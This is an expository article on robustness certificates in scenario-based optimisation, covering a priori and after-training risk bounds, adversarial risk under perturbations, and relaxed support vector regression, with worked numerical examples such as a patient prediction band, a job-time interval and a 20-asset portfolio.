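# Robustness certificates computed after training in scenario-based optimisation

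## What a robustness certificate for a learned solution says

In statistical learning and control engineering, a robustness certificate is an upper bound on how often a solution trained on data will fail on new data. The solution may be a predictor, a classifier, a controller or an investment plan. A typical certificate guarantees, with 99.9999% confidence, that the solution fails on at most 5% of new cases, even if someone perturbs each case within stated limits.

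The theory of the scenario approach provides such certificates for solutions obtained by optimising over sampled data. Its main attraction is that the same data are used to compute the solution and to assess it. In *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026) call this the dual role of data.

### A band around one hundred patients

Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*, introduce the theory with a medical example. Doctors can measure the severity of a disease, y, only with an invasive test. A simpler inspection gives a number u that carries some information about y. The aim is to find a band in the plane of u and y that gives, for every value of u, an interval in which y should lie. The band has a straight centre line, a + b·u, and a constant width, h, so an algorithm chooses three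 numbers. One hundred patients take both tests, and the algorithm picks the narrowest band that contains all hundred points.

Each patient is a scenario, a data point δ = (u, y) drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution P that describes the whole population of patients. The N scenarios form the training set. Finding the narrowest band is a scenario program, an optimisation problem with one constraint (or group of constraints) for each scenario. For example, the constraint for patient 17 is that point 17 lies inside the band. In other applications, δ may be a day's generation and load in a power grid, a set of share returns or an electrocardiogram.

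The width of the band is known as soon as the algorithm stops, but its reliability is not. The measure of reliability is the risk, the probability that the solution fails on a new scenario from P. For the band, this is the share of the population that falls outside it. The risk cannot be computed from its definition because P is unknown.

The failure rate on the training data is a poor guide to the risk. For the narrowest band, it is zero by construction, whatever the risk. If an algorithm can leave training points outside the band for a penalty, the failure rate is informative, but Garatti and Campi (2023) warn in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* that it is biased and can mislead badly, because optimisation favours solutions that happen to have few failures on the training data. An engineer could instead hold out some patients as a test set, but a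 scenario certificate allows training on all of them.

### When the new point is perturbed

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption, made so far, that a new patient's data arrive intact. It gives each data point an adversarial region, the set of perturbed versions of the point on which the solution is judged. In the simplest case the region has a fixed shape A that moves with the point, so the region around (u, y) is (u, y) + A. The adversarial risk is the probability that the solution fails on at least one point in a new scenario's region. If A contains only the zero perturbation, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk.

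Suppose the band is straight and the reading u can be off by up to r in either direction, while y stays the same. An error of r in u moves the centre of the predicted interval by |b|·r, so a patient is safe from every such error only if the point lies at least |b|·r inside the edge. The adversarial risk of the band is therefore the ordinary risk of a narrower band, with a strip of height |b|·r removed from the top and the bottom, and these strips are taller when the band is steeper.

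The perturbation need not come from an adversary. One example from Campi and colleagues is a traffic sign with a sticker on it, which a driverless car must still recognise. Much of the literature covers only perturbed inputs, as in image recognition, but the definition also allows perturbed outputs.

Engineers can also include perturbed data in training. The training perturbation set, Â, is the finite set of perturbed versions of each data point that the algorithm has to accommodate. It is finite because a constraint that must hold at infinitely many points makes the optimisation much harder. Â need not match A. An engineer can train the band on clean data alone and afterwards compute an upper bound on its adversarial risk under errors of any given size, and the bound is still rigorous.

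### Two probabilities in one sentence

The certificate has the general form "with confidence 1 − β over training sets, the risk is at most ε". For the band around one hundred patients, Campi and colleagues give ε = 11% and β = 7.73·10⁻⁴. The risk and the confidence are probabilities of different random events.

The level ε concerns new patients. If the band is held fixed and patients keep arriving from P, at most 11% of them fall outside it. The confidence parameter β concerns the training set, and is an upper limit on the probability of drawing one for which the stated bound is false. This could happen because the hundred patients were drawn at random. They might, by rare chance, all have nearly the same readings, which would produce a band far too narrow for everybody else. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) depicts the space of all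 possible training sets with a small "bad set" inside it. The risk is at most ε for any training set outside the bad set, but nothing can be concluded about the risk for one inside it.

A simulation of the patient example used an invented population, so that the true risk of any band could be computed, and rebuilt the band from 1,000 separate training sets of 100 patients. The risk varied from band to band but never reached 11%. This is unsurprising, because an exact calculation shows that only about eight training sets in 10,000 lead to a risk above that level. The average risk is just under 3%. The 11% figure is higher because it has to hold with near-certainty when there are only 100 patients. An engineer with one real training set cannot tell whether it is one of the rare sets that lead to a higher risk.

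In practice β can be so small that this hardly matters. In their tutorial, Campi and colleagues design a controller with ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, for which their formula requires 5,206 scenarios. With β = 10⁻²⁰, it requires 9,811, less than twice as many. Cutting ε tenfold from the original design would require ten times as many. Users therefore tend to set β at a millionth or less and focus on ε.

When an engineer computes certificates for several candidate solutions and then chooses one, the risk of error grows with the number of candidates, because each certificate can fail with probability up to β. Garatti and Campi advise adding these probabilities, so that M certificates all hold with confidence 1 − Mβ. With β = 10⁻⁷, the confidence for a hundred candidates is still 99.999%.

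### Independent draws from an unknown distribution

The certificate requires the scenarios to be independent draws from the same P that will produce the new cases. One patient's readings must carry no information about another's, and a hundred readings from ten patients do not count as a hundred scenarios. Share prices on successive days also violate these conditions, although their logarithmic increments satisfy them under the standard Black-Scholes model. Campi and colleagues suggest other repairs, such as using forecast errors instead of the raw series, or removing seasonal trends first. These repairs are approximations, and Campi and colleagues concede in their survey that the need for independence is a real limitation.

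"Distribution-free" means that, given such sampling, the certificate holds for any P. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which applies the theory to control, states that the uncertainty need not be Gaussian or bounded.

The certificate limits how often the whole procedure of sampling, training and certifying produces a false bound, and the limit is the same for every distribution. It does not establish which distributions are plausible after one has seen the data. Garatti and Campi consider the objection that, given any training set, a sceptic could invent a distribution that might well have produced it and under which the band has a risk far above ε. They agree that such a distribution exists, but reply that it would generate training sets with a false bound only with probability β or less.

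In the patient example, replacing the invented population with a quite different one did not change the spread of the true risk over training sets. A bad modelling guess also leaves the certificate valid, though it widens the band, which the engineer can see. The straight centre line was such a guess. It fitted the first population poorly and gave a wide band, while a curved centre line gave a much thinner one. The 11% bound held in both cases, with β rising to 3.4·10⁻³ for the curve because it has one more number to adjust.

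Some theorems described as distribution-free still place a condition on the distribution P. Campi and colleagues, in their work on adversarial actions, call their regression result distribution-free but assume that y, for a given u, has a probability density. This mild condition excludes cases where y takes some exact value with positive probability, as it would if a device rounded its readings.

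### What the certificate leaves uncovered

Risk is a probability over new points, so the certificate applies to the population as a whole and does not show whether the band is right for a particular patient. Suppose 5% of patients have a rare variant of the disease and the band misses all of them. The risk may then be 5%, well below 11%, even though the band is useless for that group. A guarantee for a single input, such as an image, would instead establish that no perturbation of that image up to a certain size changes the classifier's answer. It would not show how many other images are protected in the same way.

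The certificate covers only perturbations within the adversarial region for which it was computed. For example, a bound for errors of up to 2 units in u does not cover errors of 3 units. The engineer can use the same training data to compute bounds for larger regions, which usually grow with the region. A point counts as safe only if all its perturbed versions in the region are safe, so such a point is protected against every perturbation in that region.

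The theory covers deployment-time attacks, which alter a data point when the trained solution is already in use. Training-time attacks instead corrupt the data from which the algorithm learns, but the theory still applies to one kind. Suppose a fixed rule has moved every training point by at most a distance h. The corrupted points are then independent draws from a new distribution, and each clean point lies within h of its corrupted version. So the adversarial risk under the corrupted distribution, with a ball of radius h as the region, is an upper bound on the probability of failure on clean points. This argument fails if an attacker reads the whole training set before choosing which points to plant, because the points would no longer be independent.

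### Bounds before and after training

An engineer can compute a bound on the risk before seeing any data (a priori) or after training. An a priori bound depends only on the number of scenarios, β and, usually, the number of parameters or the richness of the model class. The 11% for the patient band is an a priori bound, computed from a binomial formula that accounts for the three adjustable numbers. Such bounds help with planning, for instance in deciding how many patients to recruit.

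An a posteriori bound, or post-hoc certificate, is computed from the solution that training produced. It depends mainly on the number of support elements, the training points whose removal changes the solution. In the patient example, three points touch the edges of the band and determine it, while deleting any of the other 97 leaves the band unchanged. The number of support elements is called the complexity of the solution, and a lower complexity gives a lower bound. If the solution also fails on some training points or on their perturbed versions, those points are counted too, and the total is called the adversarial complexity.

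For the straight band, computing the bound after training gains nothing, because the solution rests on three points for practically every training set. With a model of 200 parameters, the solution may rest on 10 points for one data set and 150 for another. An a priori bound has to allow for the larger number, while an a posteriori bound can be tighter when the solution rests on few points.

*Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) argues that the computation needed to find the complexity typically grows exponentially with the number of scenarios, and that the resulting bound on the risk is still conservative. A shortcut from Garatti and Campi partly avoids this problem by removing the satisfied constraints one at a time and putting each back if the solution changes. The result may overstate the complexity, in which case the bound is looser than it could be but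 still valid.

### From robust control to learning

The scenario approach began in robust control, where an engineer wants a controller that works for every admissible value of an uncertain quantity, such as a physical parameter of the plant. This usually means infinitely many constraints, and many such problems are computationally intractable. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, instead sampled a finite number of the constraints and calculated how many samples suffice for a level of robustness that the designer specifies in advance. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *Variable Robustness Control*, argued that accepting a guarantee of 99% instead of 100% may allow a much better-performing design. Later work let the designer discard or relax constraints, and Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, extended the link between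 complexity and risk to non-convex problems, where risk can also mean misprediction. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, see the "wait-and-judge" papers, which moved the assessment to after the solution is computed, as a major turning point. By then the scenarios were often past observations instead of samples from an engineer's model, and the theory had become a theory of learning from data.

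## A solution robust on every training point, bounded before and after training

Finding the smallest interval that contains N points on a line is one of the simplest scenario programs. The points might be 500 measurements of how long a machine takes to finish a job, and the interval would then be a prediction for the next job. Wooding and colleagues write the problem as a linear program with two decision variables, the centre o and the half-width w, that minimises w subject to |δᵢ − o| ≤ w for every measurement δᵢ. The resulting interval runs from the smallest measurement to the largest, and its risk is the probability that the next measurement falls outside it.

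### Robust constraints as ordinary constraints

Suppose each measurement can be off by up to r in either direction, so the adversarial region of δ runs from δ − r to δ + r. A robust interval must contain the whole region of every training point. This imposes infinitely many conditions per point, but they reduce to one, |δᵢ − o| + r ≤ w. The solution is the original interval extended by r at both ends.

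The robust problem is itself a scenario program, with the same 500 scenarios and two decision variables. Each scenario still contributes one constraint, but the constraint is stricter. A new measurement violates it exactly when at least one of the measurement's perturbed versions falls outside the interval. The ordinary risk of the robust program is therefore the adversarial risk, so any theorem that bounds the risk of a scenario program also bounds the adversarial risk here.

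The same reduction works for every convex program. Let X(δ) be the set of decisions that satisfy the constraint of scenario δ. A robust decision must lie in the intersection of the sets X(δ′) over all perturbed versions δ′ of δ. The theory of convex scenario programs requires closed convex sets, and an intersection of such sets is also closed and convex. The adversarial region can have any shape, because only the sets of decisions have to be convex. The number of scenarios stays at N however many perturbed versions each one has, because the versions of one scenario are not independent draws.

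The reduction is useful only if a solver can handle the stricter constraint. For the interval, the solver needs to check only the two ends of each region. Without such a shortcut, training usually enforces the constraint on a finite set Â of perturbed versions. The ordinary risk of the resulting program is the adversarial risk for Â, which may be lower than the adversarial risk for the full region A.

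### A bound from the number of parameters

Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied solutions computed from randomly sampled constraints and the confidence one can have in them. The standard a priori bound for such solutions comes from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008). For a convex program with d decision variables and N scenarios, the probability of drawing a training set for which the risk V exceeds ε satisfies

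P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of N independent trials succeed when each succeeds with probability ε. To obtain a certificate, an engineer sets this expression equal to β and solves for ε.

For the interval, a short argument produces the formula. Assume that the measurements have a continuous distribution, and replace each one by the share of the population that lies below it. The 500 measurements become 500 independent uniform points between 0 and 1, which cut that range into 501 gaps. The risk is the first gap plus the last. All the gaps have the same statistical behaviour, so this sum has the same distribution as the first gap plus the second, which is the position of the second-smallest point. That position exceeds ε exactly when fewer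 than two of the 500 points land below ε. The probability of this event is

(1 − ε)⁵⁰⁰ + 500 ε (1 − ε)⁴⁹⁹,

which is the bound for d = 2. Setting it equal to β = 10⁻⁴ gives ε ≈ 0.023. With 99.99% confidence, the interval misses at most 2.3% of future measurements.

The interval extended by r at both ends has the same 2.3% bound on its adversarial risk for every r, so protecting against larger errors widens the interval without changing the certificate. This holds because the engineer retrains the interval for each r. If the interval stays fixed while r grows, its adversarial risk can rise but not fall.

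The number of variables d enters the formula because at most d scenarios can be support elements in a convex program with d variables. This follows from Helly's theorem, which states that if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have no point in common. The N constraint sets and the set of decisions with a better objective value than the solution have no common point, because no feasible decision has a better value. By the theorem, some d + 1 of these N + 1 sets have no common point. One of them must be the set of better decisions, since the constraint sets all contain the solution. The other d are constraints that together rule out any improvement. Removing any other scenario leaves the solution unchanged, so only the scenarios behind these d constraints can be support elements.

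Two points always determine the interval when the distribution is continuous. Campi and Garatti call a program fully supported if it has exactly d support elements with probability one, and their formula is an equality for such programs. The smallest disk around a set of points in the plane is not fully supported, because it has three variables, two for the centre and one for the radius, but two points far apart can determine it. For the disk, the formula is still a valid upper bound, but it overstates the probability of a high risk.

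The 2008 bound is much tighter than the one it replaced, C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. With ten variables, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, it reduced the required number of scenarios from 8,675 to 2,942. For the interval, the older bound gives 4.1%, compared with 2.3% from the 2008 bound.

Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, points out that outside the convex case the binomial formula needs an extra assumption, which rules out many discrete distributions and which nobody can check when P is unknown. Berger proves a slightly weaker bound without that assumption. With N = 500, β = 10⁻⁴ and solutions that always depend on at most two points, the bound is about 3.0%.

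### Twenty parameters and three support elements

An investor wants to divide a sum of money among 20 assets on the basis of their losses in 500 past periods, which are assumed to be independent draws. The investor chooses the shares p₁, ..., p₂₀ and the smallest number L such that the portfolio would have lost no more than L in any of the 500 periods. The shares must add up to one, so 19 of them are free, and L makes 20 decision variables. If the recorded loss on asset j can be off by up to rⱼ, the robust constraint for a period with losses ℓ₁, ..., ℓ₂₀ is

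p₁(ℓ₁ + r₁) + ... + p₂₀(ℓ₂₀ + r₂₀) ≤ L.

This constraint is linear in the shares and L, so the robust program is no harder to solve than the original. For d = 20, N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, the a priori bound on the adversarial risk is 8.0%.

Suppose the best plan puts money into only three assets. The requirement that no share be negative then holds the other 17 shares at zero. This requirement does not come from a scenario, so it does not add to the number of support elements. Two free shares and L remain, and if there are no ties, exactly three periods determine them. The solution therefore has three support elements, although the program has 20 variables.

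Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, give a bound that depends on this count. For each k, consider the equation

β/(N + 1) · Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, with the sum over m from k to N.

For k < N it has exactly one solution t(k) between 0 and 1. Let ε(k) = 1 − t(k), and let s be the number of support elements that the engineer finds after training. The theorem states that

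P(V > ε(s)) ≤ β.

The table gives the bounds for N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴. With three support elements, ε(3) is 3.8%, less than half the a priori bound.

| k | Computed after training, with k support elements | Fixed before training, for a program with k variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 8.0% |

Computing the investor's bound after training lowers it whenever the solution depends on 15 periods or fewer. The bound is 7.9% with 15 periods and 8.2% with 16, compared with 8.0% a priori. With all 20 possible support elements, it is 1.4 percentage points above the a priori bound. For the interval, the number of support elements is always two, so computing the bound after training always raises it, from 2.3% to 3.4%.

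The a priori bound is exact for fully supported programs, so no theorem valid for all convex programs could improve on it at every count. Campi and Garatti left open whether some function could improve on it at certain counts without being worse at others. An investor who does not want to choose between the a priori and a posteriori bounds can compute both with β/2 and use the smaller. Using β/2 raises each bound by about two tenths of a percentage point.

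Campi and Garatti tested the after-training bound by fitting the smallest sphere around 1,000 points drawn from a 100-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The program had 101 variables, but only 28 points lay on the sphere's surface. With β = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the risk was 15.17% before training and 6.71% after, while the true risk was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of points on the surface ranged from 20 to 43, and the true risk never exceeded the after-training bound. On average, the true risk was 0.44 times that bound.

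The after-training bound also covers problems with no finite number of parameters, for which the a priori formula is useless. One example is finding the smallest convex region that contains a set of points in the plane. For 250 Gaussian points, the region had ten corners and the bound was 14.7% with β = 10⁻⁶. If the points lie on a circle instead, every point is a corner and the bound is 100%. That bound is accurate because the region contains almost none of the circle.

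Finding the count takes fairly little computation in a convex program. Only a constraint that holds with equality at the solution can be a support element, so the engineer needs to run the removal test only on those constraints. The investor with three decisive periods would solve the program three more times.

Planning is harder than with an a priori bound, because the number of scenarios needed for a target risk depends on a count that is not yet known. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses an iterative algorithm that assumes a count, calculates how many scenarios would suffice, draws them afresh and checks the actual count.

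For cases where more data arrive after training, Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, derive a bound that combines the count with the number of failures on the new scenarios. They also note that d in the a priori formula can be replaced by a smaller number if the structure of the problem guarantees in advance that the count never exceeds that number.

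### Why the bound can depend on the count

Choosing a statistical bound after looking at the data often makes it invalid. In the wait-and-judge method, however, N and β determine the entire list ε(0), ε(1), ..., ε(N) before any data arrive. The data decide only which entry applies. The theorem also accounts for all the entries together, because β limits the sum

P(s = 0 and V > ε(0)) + P(s = 1 and V > ε(1)) + ... + P(s = N and V > ε(N)).

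Each term is the probability of finding a particular count and then stating a false bound. These events cannot occur together, so the terms sum to the total probability of a false certificate.

The polynomial equation comes from Campi and Garatti's proof that this sum is at most β. Suppose k scenarios all support the solution computed from them alone, and that solution has risk v. In a training set of m scenarios, these k determine the overall solution if their solution also satisfies the other m − k constraints, which happens with probability (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. There are C(m, k) ways to choose the k scenarios, so solutions with count k and risk v carry the weight C(m, k)(1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. With these weights, the probabilities for all counts and risks sum to one for every m, because every training set produces some count and some risk.

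The proof averages these totals over m from 0 to N and multiplies the average by β, so the result is β. With t = 1 − v, the left side of the polynomial equation is the contribution of count k to this scaled average, and the right side is the weight for m = N, the actual size of the training set. The two sides are equal when v = ε(k). For any higher risk, the weight for N is smaller than the scaled average. The probability of drawing a training set of size N that makes the certificate false is therefore at most β.

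The guarantee does not hold separately for the training sets that produce a particular number of support elements. In some problems, the risk exceeds ε(1) whenever there is exactly one support element. The theorem then implies that having exactly one is very rare.

### Why the count cannot replace the number of variables

Putting the observed number of support elements into the a priori formula is a mistake, as Campi and Garatti show with an example in the plane. For an investor who has found three support elements, the bound computed after training is 3.8%. The 2.8% in the right-hand column of the table is the a priori bound for a program with three variables.

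In their example, each scenario is a curve, and the task is to find the lowest point that lies on or above every sampled curve. A small proportion p of the curves are V-shaped, and the rest are U-shaped and lie lower. If the training set contains at least two V-shaped curves, two of them support the solution. A single curve supports the solution only when the training set has one V-shaped curve or none, and the solution then fails on practically every new V-shaped curve, so its risk is at least p.

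With N = 500 and β = 10⁻⁴, the a priori formula for one variable gives ε = 1.83%. If p is just above this value, the probability of drawing at most one V-shaped curve is about 0.00103. Whenever this happens, the count is one and the stated bound is false, so the probability of error is about ten times the permitted 0.0001. The wait-and-judge bound for a count of one is 2.9%, which is high enough to avoid the problem.

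If a program has only one variable, every training set gives a count of at most one, so a low count doesn't suggest an unlucky sample. In the plane, however, a count of one can mean that the sample happened to miss an important group of scenarios. The extra percentage point in the investor's bound covers this possibility. This increase is modest, and with it the investor doesn't have to prove in advance how many periods could ever matter.

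Ties in the data can also make the count misleading. Suppose the machine's timer rounds to the nearest second and two jobs share the longest time. Deleting either one leaves the interval unchanged, so by the usual definition neither is a support element. If two jobs also share the shortest time, the count is zero, even though the data clearly determine the interval. The 2016 theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the support elements alone reproduce the solution with probability one. Wooding and colleagues use a later version that doesn't need this assumption. It defines the complexity as the size of the smallest group of scenarios that reproduces the solution, which for the rounded times is two, one job from each end. The later version changes the polynomial slightly, but the figures in the table stay the same to the precision shown.

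Campi and colleagues use a two-sided version, which bounds the risk from below as well as above. With three support elements and the same N and β, its upper limit is 3.9% instead of 3.8%. The lower limit requires the assumption about ties.

### When the constraints conflict

Every bound so far assumes that some decision satisfies all N constraints. This always holds for the interval, because it can grow until it contains every region. But if the engineer limits its width, no interval satisfies the program when the smallest and largest measurements, each extended outward by r, are further apart than the limit.

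In classification, requiring robustness can create a conflict between training points. Suppose two training points with opposite labels lie 3 units apart, and the adversarial region of each is a disk of radius 2. The disks overlap, so a classifier that is correct on both would have to give each point in the overlap two different labels, which no classifier can do, however flexible. If the regions were small enough not to overlap, the same data would allow a robust solution.

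Campi and Garatti extended their 2008 theorem to programs that may have no solution. The binomial formula then bounds the probability that a solution exists and has a risk above ε. This gives no guarantee to an engineer whose program has no solution, and a weaker one when solutions are rare. If only one training set in a hundred yields a solution and β = 10⁻⁴, up to 1% of the solutions that do exist could have a risk above ε.

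They expected non-existence to be rare in normal problems, with a probability that vanishes as N grows. This is plausible when a solution is missing because there are too few constraints to keep it bounded. But a solution can also be missing because scenarios conflict, and conflicts become more common with more data. If two randomly drawn scenarios have a positive probability of contradicting each other, a large enough training set will almost certainly contain such a pair.

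Deleting the conflicting points and applying the formula to the remainder would give an invalid certificate, because the remaining points were selected for being compatible with one another and are no longer independent draws from P. Relaxation avoids this selection by keeping all N points and adding a penalty to the objective for each violation. Wooding and colleagues note that a relaxed program always has a solution if the decisions range over a closed and bounded set.

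## Regression when no solution is robust on every training point

A few awkward training points can make a robust prediction band too wide to be useful, or impossible if the width has a limit. Relaxation deals with both cases by letting a solution fail on some scenarios in return for a lower objective value. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, showed that the risk of such a solution still lies in a narrow range determined by its complexity. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, applied this result to support vector regression, a standard method for fitting a band to data. Campi and colleagues added perturbations in their 2025 work on adversarial actions.

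### One slack variable for each data point

A band consists of all points (u, y) with |y − w·u − b| ≤ γ. Its centre line is y = w·u + b, where w has one coefficient for each component of the input u. Campi and colleagues call γ the width of the band, although γ is the vertical distance from the centre line to either edge, and the edges are 2γ apart vertically.

Training uses M versions of each data point, which together form its set Â. The relaxed program is to minimise

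γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ(ξ₁ + ... + ξ_N)

subject to

|y′ − w·u′ − b| ≤ γ + ξᵢ for every training version (u′, y′) of every point i,

with γ ≥ 0 and every ξᵢ ≥ 0. The term τ‖w‖² discourages steep centre lines. The numbers ξ₁, ..., ξ_N are slack variables. At the solution, ξᵢ is the distance by which the worst training version of point i lies outside the band, or zero if all M versions are inside. Each unit of slack costs ρ. All versions of a point share one slack variable, so a point with four versions outside costs no more than a point with only its worst version outside. Enough slack satisfies even conflicting constraints.

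The penalty weight ρ controls how many points the band leaves outside. Suppose n points have a training version outside the band. Widening the band by a small amount h adds h to the objective, but also shortens n slacks by h each, which subtracts nρh. At the optimum, widening cannot lower the objective, so n is at most 1/ρ. The same argument for narrowing the band shows that at least 1/ρ points are either outside or on the edge, as long as γ is positive. With ρ = 4, 1/ρ is less than one, so no point is outside. With ρ = 0.05, at most 20 points are outside, whether the training set has 100 points or 100,000. An engineer who wants to leave out a fixed share of the data therefore has to lower ρ in proportion to 1/N.

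The regression program is a special case of a more general one. Let θ be any decision, c(θ) a convex cost, and f(θ, δ) a function, convex in θ, that is positive when θ fails on δ. The engineer minimises c(θ) + ρ(ξ₁ + ... + ξ_N) subject to f(θ, δ′) ≤ ξᵢ for every training version δ′ of scenario i. Campi and colleagues also prove their bounds for this general program, in which the adversarial region may vary in shape and size between data points.

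### Deleting constraints instead

Before relaxation, engineers usually resolved conflicts between constraints by removing some scenarios and their constraints, solving the program with the rest, and accepting that the solution might fail on the removed scenarios. Wooding and colleagues count the extension of the theory to discarded constraints among its foundations, and they cite later work on when the tightest guarantees still hold after removal.

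A bound for this method has to account for the choice of which scenarios to delete, and there are about 10³⁴ ways to delete 19 out of 500. Finding the best ones to delete is also a hard combinatorial problem.

In a relaxed program, the optimisation determines which points stay outside, and the problem remains convex. The penalty depends on distance, so a point just beyond the edge adds only a small penalty, whereas deletion treats near and distant points alike. A distant outlier still has only a limited effect on the relaxed band. Once a point is outside, moving it further away adds the same amount to the objective value of every nearby band, so the best band does not change.

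### Which training points count

Only the training perturbation set Â enters the program, so only Â affects the band. The engineer uses the adversarial region A afterwards to judge the band, so changing A requires no retraining. The points in Â may come from A or, as an extra precaution, from outside it.

The bound depends on the adversarial complexity of the trained band. This is the number of training points that meet at least one of three conditions:

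1. some version in the point's adversarial region A lies outside the band;
2. some version in Â lies exactly on the edge of the band;
3. some version in Â lies outside the band.

A point that meets several conditions still counts once. If all of Â belongs to A, the third condition adds nothing to the first.

An example with five job times shows how the conditions differ. There is no input u, so the band is an interval. The jobs took 215, 220, 230, 240 and 290 seconds, Â contains errors of −10, 0 and +10 seconds, and ρ = 0.4. The optimal interval runs from 210 to 250 seconds. The 290-second job lies outside it. The 215-second job lies inside, but its version at 205 seconds does not. The 220-second job has a version at 210 seconds and the 240-second job has one at 250 seconds, so both jobs are on the edge. All three versions of the 230-second job are strictly inside.

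If the engineer judges this interval without perturbations, A contains only the zero error. The 290-second job then meets the first condition, the 220-second and 240-second jobs meet the second, and the 215-second job counts only because of the third, so the complexity is four. For the same interval, the complexity is still four if A allows errors of up to 10 seconds. If A allows errors of up to 25 seconds, the 230-second job could appear as 205 or 255 seconds, so it counts too and the complexity is five.

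Counting only the points that meet the first condition gives the failure rate on the training data under attack, which is biased, as any training failure rate is. The number of points on the edge of the band measures how closely the optimisation has fitted the band to these data.

### From the count to an upper and a lower bound

Two functions of the count k give the bounds. For each k from 0 to N − 1, consider the equation

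C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ = β/(2N) · Σ₁ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ + β/(6N) · Σ₂ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ,

where Σ₁ runs over i from k to N − 1 and Σ₂ runs over i from N + 1 to 4N. The equation has exactly two solutions with t ≥ 0. If t₁(k) is the smaller and t₂(k) the larger, the upper and lower risk-bounding functions are

ε₊(k) = 1 − t₁(k) and ε₋(k) = max{0, 1 − t₂(k)}.

For k = N, the equation is 1 = β/(6N) · Σ₂ C(i, N) tⁱ⁻ᴺ. Its only solution gives the lower bound, and the upper bound is 100%.

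The equation extends the one from the wait-and-judge theorem, which compared training sets of size N with smaller ones. Here half of β goes to a sum over smaller training sets, which determines the upper bound, and the other half goes to a sum over larger training sets, up to size 4N, which determines the lower bound. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (Campi and Garatti, 2021) used the same two functions for programs without perturbations. Perturbations change only the count used as input to these functions.

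Let s be the adversarial complexity. Theorem 1 of Campi and colleagues assumes that Â lies inside A and that y has a probability density for a given u. It states that, with probability at least 1 − β over training sets,

ε₋(s) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ ε₊(s).

Theorem 2 drops the requirement that Â lie inside A and keeps only the upper bound. When Â extends beyond A, the count includes points that fail only under perturbations outside A, so it measures the probability of failing somewhere in A or Â, which may be well above the adversarial risk for A. An upper bound on this larger probability is also an upper bound on the adversarial risk, but a lower bound on it may exceed that risk.

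Theorem 2 also applies when an engineer trains on perturbed data and wants to know the ordinary risk. The adversarial region then contains only the zero perturbation, and Â extends beyond it.

The upper bound that Wooding and colleagues use does not need the density when the engineer judges a relaxed program on the same versions as in training. Its count then includes every violated scenario, plus enough of those on the edge to reproduce the solution.

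An engineer has to solve the polynomial equation numerically. Campi and colleagues also give explicit formulas, which are easier to read but looser:

ε₊(k) ≤ k/N + (2√(k+1)/N)(√ln(k+1) + 4) + (2√(k+1)/N)√ln(1/β) + ln(1/β)/N

ε₋(k) ≥ k/N − (3√(k+1)/N)(√ln(k+1) + 2) − (3√(k+1)/N)√ln(1/β)

The formulas show that both bounds approach k/N as the training set grows. The gap shrinks at a rate of 1/N if k stays fixed, and √(ln N)/√N at worst. β affects the bounds only through its logarithm.

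With moderate amounts of data, however, the formulas give much looser bounds than the polynomial equation. For N = 500, k = 24 and β = 10⁻⁴, the upper formula gives about 0.24, while the equation gives 0.11. The lower formula gives a negative number, while the equation gives 0.016. With N = 50,000 and the same ratio k/N, the upper formula improves to about 0.067.

### Five bands around a noisy curve

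Campi and colleagues illustrate the theorems with 500 artificial data points scattered around the sinc function, which has a central peak with smaller ripples on both sides. The amount of noise depends on u. A straight centre line would fit badly, so they use a Gaussian kernel, which builds a curve as a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one for each training version. The curve therefore has 500 weights when trained on clean data and 2,500 when trained on five versions of each point. An a priori bound based on the number of variables gives no guarantee here, because there are at least as many weights as data points.

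The adversarial region around each point is a disk, so perturbations can affect both u and y. Its radius is |cos(3u/2 + π/3)|/20, which is at most 0.05. Campi and colleagues train five bands with β = 10⁻⁴ and τ = 10⁻³. Two use only the clean data, and two robust bands use the centre of each disk and its top, bottom, left and right extremes. The fifth, here called the inflated band, uses the centre and four points at 1.5 times the radius, which lie outside the disk.

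| Band | ρ | Width γ | Points with a training version outside | Complexity without perturbation | Bounds on the ordinary risk | Adversarial complexity | Bounds on the adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0.3765 | 0 | 7 | 0–5.5% | 24 | 1.6–11% |
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.1998 | 19 | 21 | 1.3–9.9% | 67 | 7.2–22% |
| Robust | 4 | 0.4256 | 0 | 3 | at most 3.9% | 7 | 0–5.5% |
| Robust | 0.05 | 0.2472 | 19 | 25 | at most 11% | 32 | 2.5–13% |
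| Inflated | 4 | 0.4596 | 0 | 4 | at most 4.4% | 4 | at most 4.4% |

The clean band with ρ = 4 contains all 500 data points, seven of which lie on its edge. Without perturbations, its complexity is therefore seven and its risk is at most 5.5%. When the engineer replaces each point with a disk to account for perturbations, 24 disks extend beyond the edge of the same band. These include the disks around the seven edge points, since a disk centred on the edge is partly outside, so those points are not counted again. The upper bound on the risk doubles to 11%.

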